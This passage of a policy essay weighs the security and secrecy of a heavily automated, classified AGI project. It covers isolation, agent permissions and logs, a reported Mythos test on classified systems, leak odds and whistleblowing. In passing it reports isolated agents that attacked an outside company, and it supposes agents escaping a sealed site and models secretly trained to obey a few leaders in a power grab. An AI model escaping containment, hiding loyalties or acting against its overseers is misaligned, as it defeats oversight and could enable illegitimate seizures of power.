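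Keeping a model secret also stops outsiders from training a smaller model to imitate its answers. Commercial labs cannot prevent this with models they release, and OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek trained a model this way. Sella Nevo, the lead author of a RAND study on protecting model weights, told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to keep attackers from extracting sensitive information, including the weights, from a model on the internet.

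### What isolation costs

RAND's study grades security from SL1, which protects against amateur hackers, to SL5, which protects against the most capable states. Such a state can assign more than 1,000 people to spy on a target. They can include hackers, recruiters of agents and specialists who study a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions. A project with SL5 protection would probably need a sealed site with its own servers, no connection to outside networks, guards, strict limits on what each person can access, and computer parts from vetted suppliers.

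Complete isolation would prevent agents from attacking outside companies and make remote theft much harder, but it would do little to stop an agent from attacking another system on the same site. To guard against that, a project would rely on strict permissions, which limit what each agent can open, change or start, and on logs of each agent's actions. Logs help investigators reconstruct an incident, but they don't prevent the damage if nobody reads them until afterwards.

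Permissions work well for tasks with clear boundaries, such as sorting training examples, which does not require access to the weights. But an agent that repairs the system storing the weights may need broad access to that system, so a careful project would make this one of the last jobs it automates. Gekker and colleagues list two measures that could help: tamper-resistant hardware modules that hold weights, and chips that keep code and data encrypted in memory during use. Their experts rank both among the top ten priorities, which suggests that a project could not yet rely on them fully.

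Isolation would make research slower. Engineers and agents at AI companies constantly download software, and an isolated site would have to inspect each new version before installing it. Agents could not look anything up online. Harris and Harris accept that security measures will slow research, and argue that either too much or too little security could cause a lab to fall behind China. They want the government to help pay for tools that make secure work easier.

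Former OpenAI researcher Will DePue wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. Unlike a company, a government project would not need to please customers or investors, but it would face the same tradeoff between speed and security if it were racing China.

Isolation also puts off talented people. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Nevo replied that SL5 does not require everyone to work in a sealed facility, because most lab work does not involve direct access to the weights. Only the small groups handling the most sensitive parts would need the strictest rules.

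Automation helps with this problem, since a project that needs 376 people has fewer to persuade than one that needs 1,000. But automation may also make it harder to limit the strict rules to small groups. Thousands of agents would run on the sensitive model, and their supervisors would need broad access to what the agents did. The small groups Nevo describes could then include much of the remaining staff.

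### Senator Warner's claim about classified systems

All of this assumes that classified networks are much harder to break into than commercial ones. Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, cast doubt on that at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11, 2026. He said that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours." He said his source was General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

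The claim was therefore secondhand, and Warner made it while arguing for mandatory testing of AI models before release. An anonymous US official later gave a narrower account in the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly secure systems and it had found some vulnerabilities within hours, but this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

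The quotation spread after *The Economist* printed it, and some social media users took it to mean the NSA had confirmed an outside attack. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI* reports that the government was testing its own defenses. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, said it would be a mistake to read the claim literally, because the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions.

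The narrower account is better supported, and it is still worrying for a classified project. The NSA has not said what it found, so outsiders cannot tell how much access the testers gave Mythos or how serious the flaws were. If a model can find weaknesses in secure government systems within hours, a project that filled its site with such models would have workers with the skills to defeat the site's defenses. Choosing another company's model might not avoid the problem, since more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders wrote that Mythos was "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software flaws.

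The project's security team could also use the model to find and repair weaknesses before the research agents started work, then repeat the search whenever a more capable model arrived. Defenders control the network and can fix what they find. But they need enough time to do this between receiving a new model and putting it to work, and a project in a hurry would be tempted to shorten that time.

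### The security staff

The table gives a rough count of the people these measures need in the example project, in addition to those who read alarms from its monitoring system. All the assumptions are illustrative.

| Job | Assumption | People |
|---|---|---|
| Approving risky actions by agents | 3,000 requests a day, with two people spending two minutes each | 25 |
| Inspecting imported software, data and models | 100 items a day, at one hour each | 13 |
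| Controlling access to the weights | Two people on duty at all hours | 10 |
| Responding to incidents | Two people on duty at all hours | 10 |
| Attacking the site's own defenses as a test | One permanent team | 20 |
| Investigating possible human insiders | One investigator for every 50 of the 376 staff | 8 |

These 86 jobs raise the total from 376 to 462, still less than half the original 1,000 researchers. A project without agents would also need most of these jobs, but not the 25 people who approve agents' actions, and it would need more investigators. The number of approvers is the least certain figure, because it depends on how many actions the project lets agents take without approval. If each of 30,000 agents made one request a day, the project would need 250 approvers.

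Many security jobs should be easier to fill than research jobs, because the government already employs people with the right experience and clearances. AI companies also recruit from this group. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and Anthropic has recruited intelligence veterans to watch for risks among its own staff. Anthropic has also told investors that people using false identities apply for its jobs and that state-backed groups could pressure its employees.

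Intelligence veterans know how to investigate people, but fewer know how AI agents misbehave or how to secure a training system. In August, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, a person familiar with the change told Reuters. A classified project would need similar engineers with security clearances. If it could not find enough, it would have to restrict its agents more tightly, which would slow its research.

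## How a smaller staff affects secrecy

The last step of the staffing argument is that a project with fewer people is easier to hide, because anyone who knows a secret can reveal it. The example project now has 462 people in place of 1,000 researchers. But chips, buildings and power lines can also reveal a project, and one that replaces people with AI agents needs more of all three. Secrecy also depends on who is looking, since a rival state has satellites and spies, while voters mostly rely on insiders to tell them.

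### How people give a project away

Many people who follow AI have assumed that a government could not build AGI in secret if it needed the best researchers, because colleagues would notice well-known people leaving their jobs and gathering at a military site.

The physicists of the Second World War are a counterexample. Leading scientists left their universities for Los Alamos, New Mexico, and the American public did not learn why until 1945. The war gave them cover, because most people expected scientists to be doing war work and many were away on other secret projects, such as radar and codebreaking. The government also took precautions. Richard Feynman later recalled that physicists leaving Princeton were supposed to buy their train tickets elsewhere, because selling many tickets to New Mexico would look odd at a small station. He bought his there anyway, and the clerk immediately connected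 him with the crates of equipment that had been going there for weeks.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

A modern project would lack the cover of a world war, and people now announce their job changes online. But an AI researcher who goes quiet attracts little attention, because AI companies already keep much of their work to themselves. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) called an October 2026 report on how these companies were trying to build self-improving AI a "rare look".

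Automation helps secrecy less than the fall in headcount suggests. Few outsiders would notice junior staff leaving to join the project, but it would still need research leaders, whose moves make the news. If the project ran inside a company, leaders who already worked there would not have to move, which might do more to hide their involvement than any cut in staff.

### The odds of a leak

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated how long large groups can keep a secret. He wanted to test claims such as a faked moon landing, which would require thousands of people to stay silent for decades. His formula for the chance that a secret comes out within t years is

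L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

where N is the number of people who know the secret and p is the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year, deliberately or by accident.

Grimes estimated p from three real secrets that insiders exposed. They were the National Security Agency's internet surveillance program (up to 30,000 people, six years), the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis (up to 6,700 people, 25 years), and faulty forensic work at the FBI (up to 500 people, six years). The estimates ranged from about 4 to 245 in a million. The table applies the lowest and highest to the example project over five years.

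| People who know | Chance of a leak, lowest p | Chance of a leak, highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (1,000 researchers and 2,000 other staff) | 6% | 93% |
| 2,462 (462 people and the same 2,000 other staff) | 5% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 462 | 1% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 11% |

At the lowest value, secrecy is likely to hold regardless of staff size. At the highest, cutting 1,000 people to 462 helps noticeably, but only if the guards and technicians don't know what the site is for. If they do, automating the research hardly changes the odds of keeping the secret.

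These figures could be too high or too low. Grimes counted whole agencies, including people who knew nothing of the secret, so the true p in his three cases was probably higher. But he could study only secrets that came out, and including those that held would have lowered the average. All three cases were also scandals, and a lawful project would give its staff less reason to expose it.

His formula assumes that the number of people stays the same. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* adapts it to a changing number, which suits a project that needs most of its people at the start. Suppose 1,000 people work on it for two years and 100 for the next three. At the highest p, the chance of a leak over five years is 40%, compared with 66% if all 1,000 had stayed. But this assumes that the 900 who left can no longer leak anything. If they are as likely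 to talk as before, the chance is still 66%, and people who lost their jobs to AI might be more likely to talk. A project therefore gains more secrecy by never hiring people than by letting them go.

Staff also differ in how much reason they have to speak. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* explains that the philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" when exposing it would do a member little harm and bring large rewards. Edward Snowden evidently thought that revealing the surveillance program was worth the risk of severe punishment. A classified AI project could make talking riskier through prosecution and less rewarding through good pay and a sense of mission. If staff came to believe that the project endangered everyone, they would have a much stronger reason to speak out.

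### A workforce that is easier to silence

The strongest argument that secrecy would be easy involves an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that they surpass people in almost every field. If AI systems did nearly all the research, a very small team of scientists could direct thousands of them, and few people would need to know that the explosion had begun.

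The argument is that strict secrecy measures are more practical with AI workers than with people. A dictatorship running an extremely secret military project could lock its scientists in for years, interrogate them regularly, record every conversation and feed them false news about the rest of the project. This would be expensive, and frightened, isolated people do poor research. The same measures cost little with AI workers, and the project can log everything they do, question them at length and erase what they remember. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems also raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

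Leaders could also use AI to monitor the remaining staff's computers for signs of a leak, or to identify likely whistleblowers and keep them off sensitive work. They could give each employee an AI assistant that used secret files to answer questions without showing the files. As agents took over people's work, managers might move those people to other teams to avoid a sudden wave of departures that outsiders could notice.

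Critics have raised several objections to the idea that an intelligence explosion could happen in secret. The table gives the usual replies and how well those replies hold for a classified project.

| Objection | Reply | For a classified project |
|---|---|---|
| The buildings and power supply would be visible | Most construction comes before the explosion, and a site that serves customers looks like one that runs agents | Works for a shared commercial site, less well for a new one |
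| It would cost billions | A company could sell weaker models and hide its best | The government has the money, but some officials and members of Congress would have to approve it |
| Foreign spies would find out anyway | The project could still hide from the public | Probably true, and a reason for concern |
| Training may need feedback from millions of customers | Automated research may not | A sealed project would have no customers to fall back on |
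| Companies change slowly and listen to their staff | Determined leaders could give a small team most of the chips | A new team avoids the problem, but merged companies would inherit it |

AI workers may not keep secrets better than people. The July attack by OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents became public because Hugging Face disclosed it. An agent that broke out of a secret site could accidentally expose the project. AI assistants could also leak secrets, because an employee might piece together a restricted design from enough of their answers, even careful ones.

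Erasing agents' memories also conflicts with oversight, because auditors need records of what the agents did. But a whistleblower or a spy would want to copy a complete set of those records.

### What a small staff cannot hide

The extra chips that agents need also take up space and use electricity. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power, draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them would need 70 megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues note that sites with more than 10,000 H100s usually have large buildings, electrical substations and a distinctive heat signature, all of which satellites can detect. A government could bury the power lines, but satellites would detect the digging. It could also put the chips in an old aluminum smelter, which already has a large power supply, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit smelters too.

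Chip purchases leave sales records. Few companies make the chips, and Scher and colleagues think that even secret government programs would probably have bought theirs through traceable channels at some point. These records are incomplete because some chips are smuggled. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have probably reached China illegally. An American project would not need to smuggle chips, but it could buy them through a contractor that was already a large customer.

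Satellite images can also reveal a data center without showing what happens inside. The United States has many data centers, and a secret project could occupy part of one. An outsider might try to show that a company had far more chips than its public models needed, but would have to know how much computing each model used. The company could hide the difference by serving the public smaller models that need less computing.

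Some AI research needs very few chips. In a 2025 study cited by Scher, Peter Barnett found that about half of the techniques behind two frontier models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s to develop. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. A project would still need large experiments to find out which techniques mattered at scale, but a few people could hide a search for new algorithms much more easily than the training of a frontier model.

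### Which detection methods weaken

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty under which countries would check one another for secret projects. They rated how useful each detection method would be for clusters of different sizes. The last column below is a judgment about what happens when AI replaces most of the researchers.

| Method | What it detects | Smallest cluster where it is very useful | Effect of a smaller staff |
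|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | What insiders know | 16 H100s | Weaker |
| Interviews and human spies | What researchers, builders and suppliers say | None; only somewhat useful at any size | Weaker for researchers, about the same for builders |
| Sales records | Purchases of chips | 16 H100s | None |
| On-site inspections | Racks and cooling equipment | 100 H100s | None |
| Satellites and aircraft | Buildings and heat | 10,000 H100s | None |
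| Power monitoring | Unusual electricity use | 10,000 H100s | None |

The ratings are expert judgments that no one has tested on a secret AI project. They also assume that countries have agreed to inspections. Without a treaty, a rival would have to rely mainly on satellites, hacking, spies and any trade data it could obtain.

The treaty would also let officials interview AI researchers and keep track of where they worked. Scher also considers lie detectors and sting operations, in which an investigator poses as a recruiter for an illegal project. All of these methods become less effective as the number of researchers falls. Scientists have not established that lie detectors work for screening, although the CIA and NSA require them for all staff.

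Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective ways to find a covert project, and secret data centers the hardest problem. He adds that once AI can do the research, a project needs only chips, not human experts. Automation therefore weakens whistleblowing as a detection method, while sales records and satellites work as well as before.

A smaller staff would do more to hide an American project from Americans than from China. The public and much of Congress would learn of the project mainly from people who had worked on it, whereas foreign governments have satellites and intelligence agencies.

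### Speaking out from a small project

Someone who told a newspaper about a classified project would probably break the law. Intelligence employees can legally complain to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but these routes depend on officials willing to act.

A small staff makes even a lawful complaint riskier. An anonymous report about an unsafe training run protects its author fairly well if 500 people know about the run, but if only 12 do, managers may need only an afternoon to work out who wrote it. AI that monitors every employee's computer would shorten the search.

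A whistleblower also has to be believed. Companies and commentators have made so many bold claims about AI that people might mistake a message such as "our AI is now improving itself" for marketing. Records of the model's work or internal correspondence would be more convincing, but copying them would be a more serious crime than talking. The project's leaders could make real warnings harder to recognize by spreading false ones.

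Governments can reward and protect people who speak out. Scher and colleagues use the US Securities and Exchange Commission as their model. It pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Their proposed treaty would cancel any non-disclosure agreement that stopped someone from reporting a violation, and would offer asylum to the person's family. Rival governments have a reason to fund such measures because they would welcome reports about one another's projects, but a government has much less reason to reward people who expose its own projects.

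Leaders can still encourage staff to report misconduct internally. In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to tell him about any activity outside the agency's charter. A project's director could issue a similar order, although it would achieve little if the director was responsible for the misconduct.

In his essay for the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo predicts that a company building AGI in secret would bring the White House in to guard against whistleblowers. If the president knew nothing about the project, a whistleblower might persuade him to shut it down. If he had already approved it, he would probably see the whistleblower as a traitor, and his staff could help suppress or discredit the claim. A classified project would have this protection from the start.

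### Fewer people who could refuse

A large staff also limits what leaders can do. In 2018, Google employees protested against the company's analysis of drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. Similarly, anyone who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers, police officers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and some of them may refuse.

AI could gradually remove a secret project's need for many willing people. Its leaders would first use AI agents for research, then for planning, hacking, surveillance and propaganda. They could train the models to obey them personally, or to appear to serve the government while secretly following a few people's orders. If AI wrote the training code and hardly anyone read it, others might not notice. Keeping the project secret would also leave courts, Congress and rival officials without comparable systems.

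As a project's staff shrinks, the chance that someone will report a crime falls slowly at first, then quickly. Suppose each person who saw clear evidence of a crime had an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report would be 99% with 462 witnesses, 63% with 100, and 18% with 20. In a project with strict compartments, the number of witnesses may be closer to 20, even if hundreds of people worked there.

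Kokotajlo also worries about well-meaning leaders, who might intend to give up their power but fear a trial for reckless decisions they had made along the way, and ask their AI how to avoid one. A leader who used AI to take power would also have to trust it with that power when the fewest people could check whether it was pursuing its own goals.

The project's AI might take over part of the employees' role as a check on the project's leaders. Kokotajlo asks whether the most powerful systems should disobey, or report to the public or the government, if the people in charge became corrupt, and whose side they should take if a company and the government disagreed. A model that would report its operators is a safeguard against a coup, but it is also an insider threat, and it could expose a lawful project if it misjudged what its operators were doing.

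The loss may be smaller than this suggests. A research project does not command an army, and taking over a country requires people and machines outside the laboratory. A large staff is also an unreliable check. The Tuskegee study continued for 25 years after doctors had a cure for syphilis, even though the agency that ran it employed hundreds or thousands of people.

### Whether secrecy is justified

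One argument for secrecy is that disclosure helps rivals. A rival that knows a method works can skip testing the alternatives, even if nobody explains the details. News of a breakthrough could also persuade a rival government to spend more and hurry. In a closer race, each side has a stronger reason to cut safety work, and the winner may be whoever cuts the most. Criminals and terrorists would also learn sooner what the systems could help them do.

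Kokotajlo once opposed openness on much the same grounds, but now thinks training AGI in secret would be both unsafe and unethical. He accepts that disclosure has costs but thinks leaders exaggerate them, because rivals will race and spy regardless. In the same AI Futures Project essay, he points out that the Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union.

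The comparison supports his argument less well if the project is heavily automated. Soviet intelligence got into the bomb program by recruiting people who worked on it, and a much smaller staff would offer fewer potential recruits. If automation made a project hard to spy on, secrecy would delay rivals for longer, which would strengthen the national security case for secrecy. The public and Congress would also be less likely to find out about the project. Hacking limits the effect, since a rival that broke into the network would not need a recruit.

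Much of the dispute is over which facts to keep secret. A rival would learn little about how to build a system from an explanation of why it is safe, for example. Kokotajlo wants company leaders to promise publicly not to train AGI in secret. Once their models reached an agreed score on certain benchmarks, the companies would publish the results of their best internal systems and let employees criticize the safety case online without prior approval. He estimates that capabilities now reach the public three to nine months after they first exist inside a company, and he expects leaders to lengthen that delay as the systems become more powerful.

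A classified project could not let its staff post freely, but it could publish test results without revealing its methods. Rivals would still learn from each result how far ahead the project was. A government might be glad to publish the results if it wanted to deter a rival, but not if it feared provoking a race.
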